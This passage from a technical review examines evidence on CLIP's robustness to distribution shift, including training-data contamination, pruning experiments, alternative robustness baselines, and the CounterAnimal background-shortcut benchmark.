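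Temperature scaling easily repairs this weakness. It adjusts a single number, equivalent to CLIP's scale factor s, until confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled images. After Tu and colleagues did this with half of ImageNet's validation images, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy, even on shifted test sets. CLIP's calibration may therefore be more robust than that of other models, but only after an adjustment that requires labels.

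Tu and colleagues also tested out-of-distribution detection, in which the model has to recognise that an image belongs to none of the available classes. CLIP was competitive with supervised models, but they used different scoring rules for the two, so the comparison partly reflects the rules. CLIP's performance also depended on the training source, and OpenAI's models beat LAION-trained ones of equal accuracy in three of five tests.

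The extended study's tests of 3D corruptions and retrieval provide little evidence about whether CLIP beats supervised models. The 3D corruptions imitate effects that depend on distance, such as fog that thickens farther from the camera, and Tu and colleagues used them only to compare CLIP models with each other. Convolutional encoders were more robust than transformers as the corruptions grew stronger. In retrieval, where the model finds the right caption for an image or the reverse, CLIP's performance largely followed its ImageNet accuracy.

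### Larger models and newer benchmarks

RoZ doesn't include OpenAI's largest CLIP models, and results from other large models suggest that its findings for small encoders may not hold for large ones. Vishniakov and colleagues tested several sizes on PUG-ImageNet, a set of photorealistic computer-generated scenes that vary an object's pose, size, texture and lighting. With the base-size ConvNeXt, the supervised model scored 32.2% and CLIP 27.0%. With the largest, the supervised model scored 35.6% and CLIP 43.2%, although the supervised model was still 8 points better on ImageNet. The largest vision transformers showed a smaller reversal, with the supervised model at 36.9% and CLIP at 38.8%. The larger CLIP models also used different training data, LAION-2B, so the improvement may come from the data, the size or both. Either way, a model can do well on artificial images that look nothing like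 ImageNet-C.

More recent benchmarks mostly test which vision-language model is the most robust, without comparing them to supervised models. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose plausible corruptions for six fields, including medical scans, driving and satellite images. They compared CLIP's ViT-L/14 with Google's SigLIP and ALIGN. CLIP had the lowest error under corruption in every field, but other measures gave different rankings. The results for driving are below. Each robustness score is relative to CLIP's, and lower scores are better.

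| Model | Clean accuracy | Error under corruption | Increase in error | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SigLIP | 80% | 1.09 | 5.94 | 0.88 |
| ALIGN | 86% | 1.05 | 10.39 | 0.91 |

CLIP ranks best on error but worst on flip rate. ALIGN's total error under corruption is only 5% higher than CLIP's, but it scores far worse on the increase in error. This score compares each model's increase with CLIP's, so it becomes very large when a corruption barely raises CLIP's error. On medical images, SigLIP scores as slightly more robust than CLIP on the same measure (0.99), although its accuracy on clean images is 59% and CLIP's is 97%.

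Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, agree with RoZ that CLIP's reputation for robustness is based on a narrow set of tests. They tested 22 vision-language models on naturally difficult images and on pictures from an image generator. An algorithm evolved the generator's prompts, such as one for green dogs in clothes on a foggy day, until a classifier got most of the pictures wrong. CLIP averaged only 38% on the generated pictures, even though it had only ten animals to choose from. SigLIP 2, a newer Google model, did best overall, so the weakness doesn't apply equally to all CLIP-style models. Jia and colleagues tested no supervised models, so the low scores don't show that supervised models would do better. As with ImageNet-A, the scores depend on which classifier the images were selected to fool.

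## Were the test images, or images in the same style, in the training data?

CLIP's largest leads over supervised models are on drawings and artworks, which are common on the web. Radford and colleagues suspected that CLIP does well mainly because most test images resemble something in its training data. If so, a test set that is a distribution shift for an ImageNet model may not be one for CLIP.

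The training data can contain the test images or near copies of them (sample contamination), or other images in the same style (domain contamination). If a test set includes a pencil sketch of a lighthouse, a copy of that sketch in the training data is sample contamination, while a pencil sketch of a teapot is domain contamination. Researchers can find copies with an image search, but to remove a style they have to decide which images belong to it and then delete millions of them.

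### Deleting test images that resemble training images

As part of their RoZ benchmark, Wang and colleagues looked for overlap between the test images and CLIP's training data. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set, so they searched YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr images that they describe as a subset of it. They embedded images with the encoder of CLIP's ResNet-50x16 and counted a test image as overlapping if its cosine similarity to a YFCC100M image exceeded a threshold. They then deleted the overlapping test images and tested CLIP again on the rest.

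CLIP's accuracy fell on the cleaned version of ImageNetV2 and rose on the cleaned version of Stylized ImageNet. Wang and colleagues conclude that overlap explains at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts.

This is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed most of the overlap, because YFCC100M is only a small part of CLIP's training data. The matching method is a bigger problem, because CLIP's encoder gives similar embeddings to pictures with similar content, so a match may be another photograph of the same kind of object. A typical, clear picture of a goldfinch is more likely than an odd one to have such a match, and CLIP is also more likely to classify it correctly. Deleting the matches can therefore make a test set harder even if CLIP never trained on its images. A fall in CLIP's accuracy would also count against its robustness only if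 the accuracy of supervised models fell less on the same cleaned set.

Wang and colleagues also searched Google Images with pictures from ImageNetV2 and found very similar or identical ones. These matches show that the pictures are on the web, where ImageNetV2's creators found them, but not that CLIP was trained on them.

### Deleting near copies from the training data

A better experiment keeps the test set fixed and retrains the model on changed training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, did this with the public dataset LAION-400M.

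Two images count as near copies if their CLIP embeddings are less than 0.05 apart. LAION-400M contains near copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. These copies could add at most 3.1 points to a model's accuracy, even if it would have got all of the copied sketches wrong without them. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M beats a supervised ResNet-101 by 22 points on ImageNet-Sketch.

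Images that are not copies may still be unusually close to a test image. To remove those as well, Mayilvahanan and colleagues pruned the training data until they were no closer to the test set than ImageNet is:

1. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and record the similarity as a limit.
2. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to that test image than the limit allows.
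3. Repeat this for all the test images, then train CLIP from scratch on what remains.

Suppose the ImageNet image closest to a lighthouse sketch has a similarity of 0.60 to it. The team would remove LAION images with similarities of 0.97 and 0.72 and keep one with 0.58. They started from a deduplicated version of LAION-400M with about 200 million images. They added ImageNet's training images so that the closest permitted images would be the same in both collections.

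The table gives the results for a ViT-B/32. Each row comes from a separate model, trained after pruning for that row's test set.

| Test set | Near copies in ImageNet | Near copies in LAION-400M | Images pruned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 18 (0.04%) | 1,553 (3.1%) | 8.3 million | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 104 (0.3%) | 297 (1.0%) | 5.7 million | 72.9 | 69.5 |
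| ImageNet-A | 10 (0.1%) | 5 (0.1%) | 0.14 million | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10 (0.1%) | 24 (0.2%) | 0.27 million | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| ObjectNet | 0 | 0 | 0.27 million | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet validation | 1,336 (2.7%) | 70 (0.1%) | 0.38 million | 68.7 | 68.6 |

Pruning lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.4 on ImageNet-R, and by almost nothing on the other sets. Pruning for all six sets at once lowered accuracy to 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 67.9% on ImageNet-R. The models in the table are not strictly zero-shot, because their training data included ImageNet's images, but pruning lowered accuracy by similar amounts when the team left those images out.

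Based on the baseline for ImageNet models, a model with the same ImageNet accuracy as the sketch-pruned model would get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The pruned model got 44.8%, so its effective robustness is about +31 points, down from about +36 before pruning. Near copies and other very close matches therefore account for only a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches.

ImageNet's training set also contains near copies of 2.7% of its own validation images, which may slightly inflate the standard accuracy of supervised models and make their drop under distribution shift look larger. The effect is probably less than a percentage point, since a good supervised model would get most of those images right without the copies.

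### What the pruning left behind

Two further results from the 2023 study suggest that similar images matter collectively, even if the closest ones do not. First, accuracy rose steadily with the similarity between a test image and its nearest LAION image. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when that similarity was 0.38, and up to 69% when LAION contained a duplicate. Second, discarding the half of the 200 million images least similar to the six test sets left the model's average accuracy unchanged at 50.7%. A model trained on 100 million images that another group had selected without regard to the test sets averaged 43.7%.

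The pruning rule matched LAION to ImageNet on the distance to the nearest training image, but not on the number of images near that distance. After pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to a test sketch was more than 90% of the rule's limit, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues noted that many sketches remained after pruning and that their study had not measured performance on a style absent from training. Measuring that would require a classifier that can recognise the style.

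### Training CLIP without drawings and artworks

A year later, a team with some of the same members built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They divide images into photographs, which they call natural, and renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. The main criterion is texture: an image is natural if it preserves fine surface detail and a rendition if its textures are flat or simplified. A third class, "ambiguous", covers mixed cases such as a photograph of a hand drawing an aeroplane.

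The team labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used 13,000 of them to train several classifiers built on a CLIP ViT-L/14. They kept the best classifier for photographs and the best for renditions, and set both confidence thresholds high enough that 98% of the accepted images in a validation set were correct. This rejected many good examples, and about 64% of the 200 million images went into neither group. The accepted images formed LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions.

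The classifiers also showed that the 2023 pruning had removed few renditions relative to the total. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the collection before pruning and at least 6.4% afterwards, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

The standard tests also needed cleaning. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images the team checked by hand, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous. The team used the classifiers to keep only clear photographs in the photograph tests and clear renditions in the rendition tests, which reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 to 15,847 images. They then trained a ViT-B/32 from scratch on each of several training sets of about 57 million images.

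| Training set | Share of renditions | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | Almost none | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random subset of LAION | 8–14% | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| LAION-Natural, 13 million images swapped for renditions | 23% | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| LAION-Natural, 16 million images swapped for renditions | 28% | 38.58 | 42.07 |

(The photograph column averages five cleaned test sets, and the rendition column averages ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five sets from DomainNet.)

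Without renditions in its training data, CLIP loses more than half its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. The best evidence that the renditions cause the difference comes from swapping images in the training set. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appear in each training set, so LAION-Natural may have fewer examples of some classes. That is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points, since accuracy on photographs would probably have fallen too.

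They call CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles an illusion. That is fair for unseen styles, for which 17.81% is the better estimate. The higher figure is still useful to someone who wants to sort sketches, who benefits from a model trained on sketches as long as it hasn't trained on the same ones. But success on sketches is poor evidence of how well the model handles styles that are rare on the web, such as thermal images.

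The photograph-trained model still does far better than chance, so some of what CLIP learns from photographs transfers to renditions. In a further experiment, the team added renditions to photograph collections of different sizes. Models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The paper recommends one to three photographs per rendition in its text but one to three renditions per photograph in a figure caption, so one of these ratios is probably backwards.

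The largest of these training sets is about a seventh the size of OpenAI's. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold at larger scales because the relative loss was stable. With training sets of 4 to 57 million images, the photograph-trained model kept about 40% of the ordinary model's accuracy on most rendition tests. This extrapolation is reasonable, but models trained on billions of images are far outside the tested range.

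### Why ordinary photographs remain unexplained

Removing renditions from the training data lowered CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R to a level that the 2024 study describes as similar to that of ImageNet-trained models. On ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2, which consist of photographs, models trained on LAION-Natural, the set without renditions, were still about as far above the ImageNet baseline as models trained on the full mixture.

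Copies of test images in the training data don't explain these gains either. LAION-400M contains near copies of 24 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 images, 5 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 and none of ObjectNet's. Accuracy changed by less than half a point when every LAION image that was more similar to these test sets than ImageNet is was left out of training. These results also make Wang and colleagues' interpretation of their ImageNetV2 result less plausible, although OpenAI's training data may contain more copies than LAION does.

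A subtler form of domain contamination is still possible. The web may contain many more photographs from unusual angles, like ObjectNet's, than ImageNet does. LAION-Natural would have kept them all, because its classifier only separated photographs from renditions. Testing this would require training CLIP without photographs from unusual angles. For ImageNet-A, it is unclear what to remove, since its images have little in common except that two classifiers misclassified them.

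The remaining robustness therefore most likely comes from the variety of web photographs, which fits the evidence that training data matter more than captions or the contrastive loss. But nobody has shown which kinds of photograph are responsible.

Domain contamination explains much of CLIP's performance on the renditions in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. These two sets account for most of its lead in plain accuracy over strong supervised models in the earlier comparisons. Its remaining advantage is mainly its effective robustness on photographs.

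### Can CLIP combine a known object with a known style?

The 2023 study left open whether CLIP could learn to recognise sketches of dogs from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats, an ability called compositional generalisation. If it can, domain contamination can help even when the training images in the test's style don't show the tested objects.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* tests this directly with models trained on controlled mixtures of photographs and DomainNet's styles. All the models below were tested on sketches of the same group of classes, and their training data all included photographs of those classes.

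| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Four other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| Four other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| Four other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

Other styles and sketches of unrelated objects together provide 17 of the 25 points between the first row and the last. CLIP can therefore learn much of what it needs for sketches without seeing a sketch of the tested object. (The four other styles include clip art and quick drawings, so even the model trained without sketches had seen something close to them.)

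The model in the third row has lower accuracy than the one in the second, although it had seen more sketches. The likely reason is that a model that has seen sketches of only some of the classes it can choose from may learn the shortcut that any sketch must show one of those classes. Training on sketches of classes that were not among the options avoided this problem and raised accuracy.

The paper suggests that the same ability explains why pruning did so little damage in 2023. The pruned collection had lost the closest matches to each test sketch but still contained millions of renditions of other things. This explanation is plausible but not yet established. The pruning rule did not remove every sketch of the tested classes, so the model may also have learned from less similar sketches of the same objects. The new experiments also used small training sets, of about 0.5 to 10 million images,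 because the team lacked the computing power for larger ones.

Recombination can also fail almost completely. On DomainNet's quick drawings, which are crude doodles, a model recognised 51% of the images from classes it had been trained on in this style, but under 2% of those from other classes. The network seemed to process these doodles largely separately from other pictures, so what it had learned about an object from photographs did not help.

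Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on images with combinations of objects that never occurred together in its training data. They could accurately predict performance from how often each object appeared separately. CLIP can thus recombine familiar objects, but the result doesn't show that it can recombine objects with styles.

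*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet lowers its accuracy on datasets that are further from ImageNet, and treats this as consistent with domain contamination. Fine-tuning could lower accuracy by erasing what CLIP had learned about the styles in those datasets, but it could also do so by distorting features that were useful for styles CLIP had never seen. The result therefore doesn't show whether those styles were in CLIP's pretraining data.

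### Do web images already contain the corruptions?

Domain contamination may extend to synthetic shifts. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar conditions, because web collections already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. They searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and related terms, and easily found images that resemble ImageNet-C's.

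This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' suspicion that CLIP does badly on ImageNet-C because its training data lack such images. Both could be partly right, since finding some of these images doesn't show how common they are. But if blur and compression are common in the training data, CLIP's modest accuracy on ImageNet-C is harder to attribute to missing data. Seeing some examples of a corruption is evidently not enough to make a model robust to it.

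Li and colleagues built a replacement for ImageNet-C with six artificial distortions that they expect to be very rare online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. Models did much worse on the new test than on ImageNet-C, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the distortions are less familiar. But they had also adjusted the strongest distortions until either people or a ViT-B did no better than chance, so some of the difficulty is deliberate. A comparison of image features supports their view more directly. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION is about 70 from the new test and about 40 from ImageNet-C.

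The web-trained classifiers in this study had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so their results don't measure zero-shot robustness. They are still evidence that a model can handle more than what it has already seen, because the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on distortions that are probably almost absent from their training data.

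## Do tests built around ImageNet favour CLIP?

Most of the evidence for CLIP's robustness relies on ImageNet both for building the shifted test sets and as the baseline. ImageNet-R contains drawings that ImageNet's annotators left out, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that supervised ResNet-50s misclassified. Effective robustness then compares accuracy on these sets with accuracy on ImageNet. Supervised models were trained on ImageNet, but it is also unfamiliar to a model trained on captioned web images, so a modest score there may understate that model's ability. The objection is that the usual evaluation targets the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models and gives CLIP a low baseline.

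A result from before CLIP fits this objection. Taori and colleagues found that among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main ones above the baseline had trained on far more data than ImageNet, although some models trained on that much data were not above it.

### More than one reference distribution

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of reference test set can reverse the result. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP-style models trained on the Flickr collection YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the reference was held-out YFCC images.

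Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both references at once. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on held-out web images, the expected accuracy under shift is

$$\beta(x,y)=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\left[w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b\right]$$

Linear regression over many models gives the weights and b, and the baseline is a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is still actual accuracy minus expected accuracy.

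As an invented example, suppose both weights are 0.5 and b is −0.8. A supervised model gets 70% on ImageNet and 50% on web images, while a CLIP-style model gets 50% on ImageNet and 70% on web images. The plane predicts 41% under shift for both. If both get 41%, the supervised model has lost 29 points from its ImageNet accuracy and the CLIP-style model has lost 9. Measured from accuracy on web images, the supervised model has lost 9 points and the CLIP-style model 29.

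Shi and colleagues built the web references by labelling images whose tags or captions matched exactly one ImageNet class and holding out 50 per class. They trained models on ImageNet, on 15 million web pairs and on mixtures of the two, and fitted each baseline to all the models together. The table shows average effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The researchers left out ImageNet-A because of how its makers filtered it.

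| Comparison | Training data | ImageNet as the only reference | Both references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | +0.07 |
| | YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |

The LAION models' lead over the ImageNet models shrinks from 11 points to nothing, and the YFCC models' lead shrinks from about 4 points to less than 1. The plane also predicts much better than the line. For the LAION comparison on ImageNet-R, R² rises from 0.22 to 0.98.

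A regression fitted to these models might absorb the difference between the groups, so models not used in the fit are a better test. For OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 models, trained on LAION-400M, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. It was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, but slightly negative on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

The effect also occurs in models other than CLIP. When Shi and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the only reference, ordinary ImageNet classifiers appeared to have 3.9 points of effective robustness on CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set of the same kind. With both references, the figure fell to 0.6 points.

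LAION contains many drawings, so accuracy on LAION images partly measures how well a model classifies drawings, and controlling for it removes the benefit of having trained on them. This control is appropriate for testing whether CLIP's training method adds robustness beyond its data, and the result agrees with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the data are responsible. It doesn't suit someone who just wants sketches classified correctly, because CLIP's accuracy on sketches is the same with or without the control.

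The result is more surprising for photographs, where CLIP keeps its advantage even when its training data contain almost no drawings. On ObjectNet, the LAION models' lead in effective robustness falls from 6.1 points to 0.6, and on ImageNetV2 from 2.6 to about zero. Perhaps CLIP is not especially good at unusual photographs, and its ImageNet score understates its skill with photographs in general.

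The method requires known training data, so it cannot be used on OpenAI's own models. It also assumes that the two references resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted sets. Averaging the weights of zero-shot and fine-tuned LAION models left 4.7 points of effective robustness unexplained, but Shi and colleagues draw no conclusion from this because the training distribution of an averaged model is unclear.

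### A test built around CLIP

Changing the reference still leaves test sets designed with ImageNet models in mind. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, a different group from the one behind RoZ, therefore built a set around CLIP's weaknesses. CounterAnimal contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal, all ImageNet classes, from the nature site iNaturalist. The team built it in four steps:

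1. Collect the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal.
2. Remove mislabelled, damaged or unclear photographs by hand.
3. Label the background of each remaining photograph, for example as snow, grass, water or sky.
4. Run one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and keep the animals for which its accuracy differs by more than 5 points between backgrounds.

For each animal, the "easy" group contains photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy (7,174 in total), and the "hard" group contains those with the background that gave the lowest (5,926). Accuracy for polar bears drops from 98% on snow to 71% on grass, and for vultures from 88% against the sky to 42% in a tree.

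The table shows average accuracy per animal, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as options.

| Image encoder | Training | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, LAION-400M | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
| | CLIP, OpenAI | 69.13 | 45.62 | 23.51 |
| | Supervised | 79.84 | 64.36 | 15.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, OpenAI | 73.08 | 56.56 | 16.52 |
| | Supervised | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, LAION-400M | 80.90 | 63.31 | 17.59 |
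| | CLIP, LAION-2B | 82.23 | 66.27 | 15.96 |
| | CLIP, DataComp-1B | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Supervised | 89.12 | 81.47 | 7.65 |

With the same encoder, the supervised model loses less accuracy than CLIP does. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these spurious features.

The drop is smaller for larger CLIP models. Among those trained on LAION-2B, it shrinks from 20.0 points with ViT-B/16 to 10.6 with ViT-bigG/14, the largest. More data of the same kind helps little. LAION-2B has five times as many pairs as LAION-400M, but training on it instead reduces the drop by only 0.9 points with ViT-B/16 and 1.6 with ViT-L/14. Filtering the data helps much more. DataComp-1B is strictly filtered and has fewer pairs than LAION-2B, yet a ViT-L/14 trained on it loses almost 7 points less than one trained on LAION-2B. More accurate models usually lose less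 anyway, so the team repeated the analysis with effective robustness and reached the same conclusions about size and filtering.

Comparing models with similar easy accuracy also narrows CLIP's deficit against supervised models. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has a hard accuracy of 45.6%, while interpolating between two old supervised networks, AlexNet and VGG-11, gives an expected figure of about 50% for a model with the same easy accuracy. OpenAI's largest ResNet (80.3% easy, 66.8% hard) does about as well as a supervised ResNet-50 (81.4% easy, 66.1% hard).

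### Does the contrastive loss add any protection?

Wang, Lin and colleagues also argue that CLIP's training objective offers no extra protection against spurious features. Their theorem uses nearly the same model as Xue and colleagues' earlier proof that contrastive training can help. As before, σ² is the variance of the animal feature and p the probability that the background matches the animal in training. The new element is that the background feature, with average size μ and variance σ_b², can be stronger than the animal feature, whose average size is 1. On images with the wrong background, CLIP's error rate is then at least about 1 − Φ(κ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

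$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma^2+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_b^2}}$$

When σ² = 1, p is close to 1 and the background feature hardly varies, κ is (3 − 2μ)/2. The formula then gives an error rate of 31% for μ = 1, the same as in Xue and colleagues' setting, and 69% for μ = 2. The theorem applies when μ is at least (σ² + 2)/2, which is 1.5 here.

The two theorems are compatible. Contrastive training can reduce the weight on the background, but a strong enough background still determines the model's prediction. The new theorem doesn't cover how a supervised model would do on the same data, so it can't establish that the two objectives are equally vulnerable.

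That claim depends on two experiments. The team fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object, each shown against its own background colour 80% of the time. When the colours changed, fine-tuning with the contrastive loss was no more robust than ordinary fine-tuning, whether or not the captions mentioned the background. On coloured digits with simulated perfect captions, contrastive and supervised training differed by no more than about 4 points, and neither was consistently ahead. But these captions named only the object and its background. The benefit Xue and colleagues describe requires captions that describe how members of a class differ from one another, so their theory would predict little benefit here too.

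### A test selected against one model

CounterAnimal uses animals and backgrounds chosen by looking at where CLIP failed, much as ImageNet-A uses images chosen by looking at where supervised ResNet-50s failed. If ImageNet-A is unfair to supervised models, CounterAnimal can be criticised as unfair to CLIP for the same reason.

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested this by repeating their procedure with a supervised ResNet-50 in place of the CLIP model. They called the result CounterAnimal-I.

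| Image encoder | Training | Drop on CounterAnimal | Drop on CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| | CLIP, OpenAI | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | Supervised | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| | CLIP, OpenAI | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| | CLIP, LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |

The ranking reverses. Averaged over the two sets, the supervised ResNet-50 drops by 21.6 points and OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 by 20.8. With ViT-B/32, the supervised model drops by 19.2 points and CLIP by 21.7. Neither kind of training has a clear advantage when the average includes a test set chosen using each kind of model.

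The team reads the reversal as evidence that the two kinds of model learn different spurious features. Some evidence supports this. The supervised ViT-B/32 was not used to choose CounterAnimal-I, yet its drop is 7 points larger on that set than on the other, so the selection affects more than the model used to make it. Of the nine animals whose backgrounds the team lists, seven have different background pairs in the two sets. A search of LAION-5B also found more pictures with the easy background than with the hard one for 36 of 44 animals (17 polar bears on snow, for instance, and one on grass).

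Some of CounterAnimal's difficulty, however, is specific to the model and prompt used to select its photographs. That model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, has a larger drop than any other CLIP model in the main comparison. Averaging OpenAI's 80 prompt templates instead of using the single selection prompt cuts its drop from 30.2 to 23.5 points. For a few animals, such as beavers, some other CLIP models do better on the "hard" background than on the "easy" one. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP has shortcuts of its own, but not that it has more of them than supervised models do.

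Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) report in *From What to How* that classifying with CLIP's text embeddings is more robust to a dataset's spurious correlations than fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's image embeddings. They show with skin lesions that the fitted classifier can amplify shortcuts in the dataset it is trained on. The text embeddings, however, are vulnerable to ambiguous words.

### Are the backgrounds really to blame?

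A drop in accuracy between two groups of photographs shows that one group is harder, but the background may not be the reason. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to identify which parts of an image CLIP uses. Their method groups image patches with similar embeddings, hides one group at a time from the encoder's attention, and records how far the similarity between image and text falls. They call an error background-driven if the regions that matter for the wrong answer overlap mainly with the background. For the remaining errors, they used GPT-4o to judge whether the wrong class looks like the right one.

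CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute 6.23% to the background in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group. These must be shares of the errors, not of all photographs, because the same breakdown attributes 60.4% to confusion between similar-looking classes, such as jaguar and cheetah, and that is more than the total error rate on either group. Background errors therefore occur on about 2.0% of easy photographs and 3.4% of hard ones, which accounts for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the groups.

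This probably understates the background's role. When two species look alike, their similarity scores are close, so a small contribution from the background can decide the answer even if CLIP relies mostly on the animal. The method would count such a mistake as a confusion between species. It also leaves out correct answers that depend on the background. Agarwal and colleagues show a water ouzel, a bird of mountain streams, that CLIP recognised from the surrounding water. Without the water, CLIP may confuse the bird with a similar species, and that error would appear unrelated to the background.

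Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, removed the background instead. They outlined the objects with a segmentation model, chose one outline, painted everything outside it grey, cropped the picture around it and classified the result. For CLIP's ViT-L/14, the accuracy gap between CounterAnimal's groups fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. They chose the outline that gave the true class the highest probability, which a real user couldn't do, but choosing it without the label gave a similar gap of 8.8 points.

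So the background seems to explain a little less than half the gap for this model. That may be an overestimate, because cropping also enlarges small animals. With AlphaCLIP, a variant that receives the outline as an extra input but still sees the whole picture, the gap shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may be harder for reasons other than their backgrounds.

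The gap was nearly unchanged, at around 10 points, for the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp. This suggests that harder photographs may account for 8 to 10 points of the gap in the earlier results, and that filtered data may mainly reduce the part due to backgrounds. If so, backgrounds would also explain little of the supervised ViT-B/16's 10-point drop, although nobody has run the masking test on supervised models.

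The masking study does not show that CLIP generally ignores backgrounds. The same CLIP model scored 17.6% on ImageNet-D, a set of generated images with objects in strange places, such as plates in a swimming pool. Masking raised this to 60.4% without using the true labels.

### Changing one thing at a time

Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR (Controlled Variants) to separate the effect of the background from other causes. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in front of 20 backgrounds, from a snowy landscape to a living room. They then made 11 further versions of each of the resulting 33,000 pictures, changing the object's size, the viewpoint, the rotation and so on, for 396,000 images in all.

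New backgrounds lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 by 24 points on average. The loss ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The table gives results for some of the 18 models tested. Its last two columns show the share of errors that the heatmap method attributes to the background.

| Model | Accuracy, new background | Accuracy, new viewpoint | Accuracy, smaller object | Background errors, new background | Background errors, smaller object |
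|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9 | 21.8 | 22.1 | 14.0% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2 | 26.1 | 25.0 | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 16.9% | 35.5% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2 | 30.3 | 32.6 | 15.7% | 30.2% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 17.8% | 32.7% |

Changing the viewpoint lowers accuracy about as much as shrinking the object does, but only shrinking causes a sharp rise in the share of errors due to the background. In one example, CLIP correctly classified an elephant on a railway track, but labelled the image "freight car" when the elephant was smaller. Larger models make fewer errors, and the share due to backgrounds hardly changes. They therefore make fewer background errors in total, which is compatible with CounterAnimal's finding that larger models lose less accuracy.

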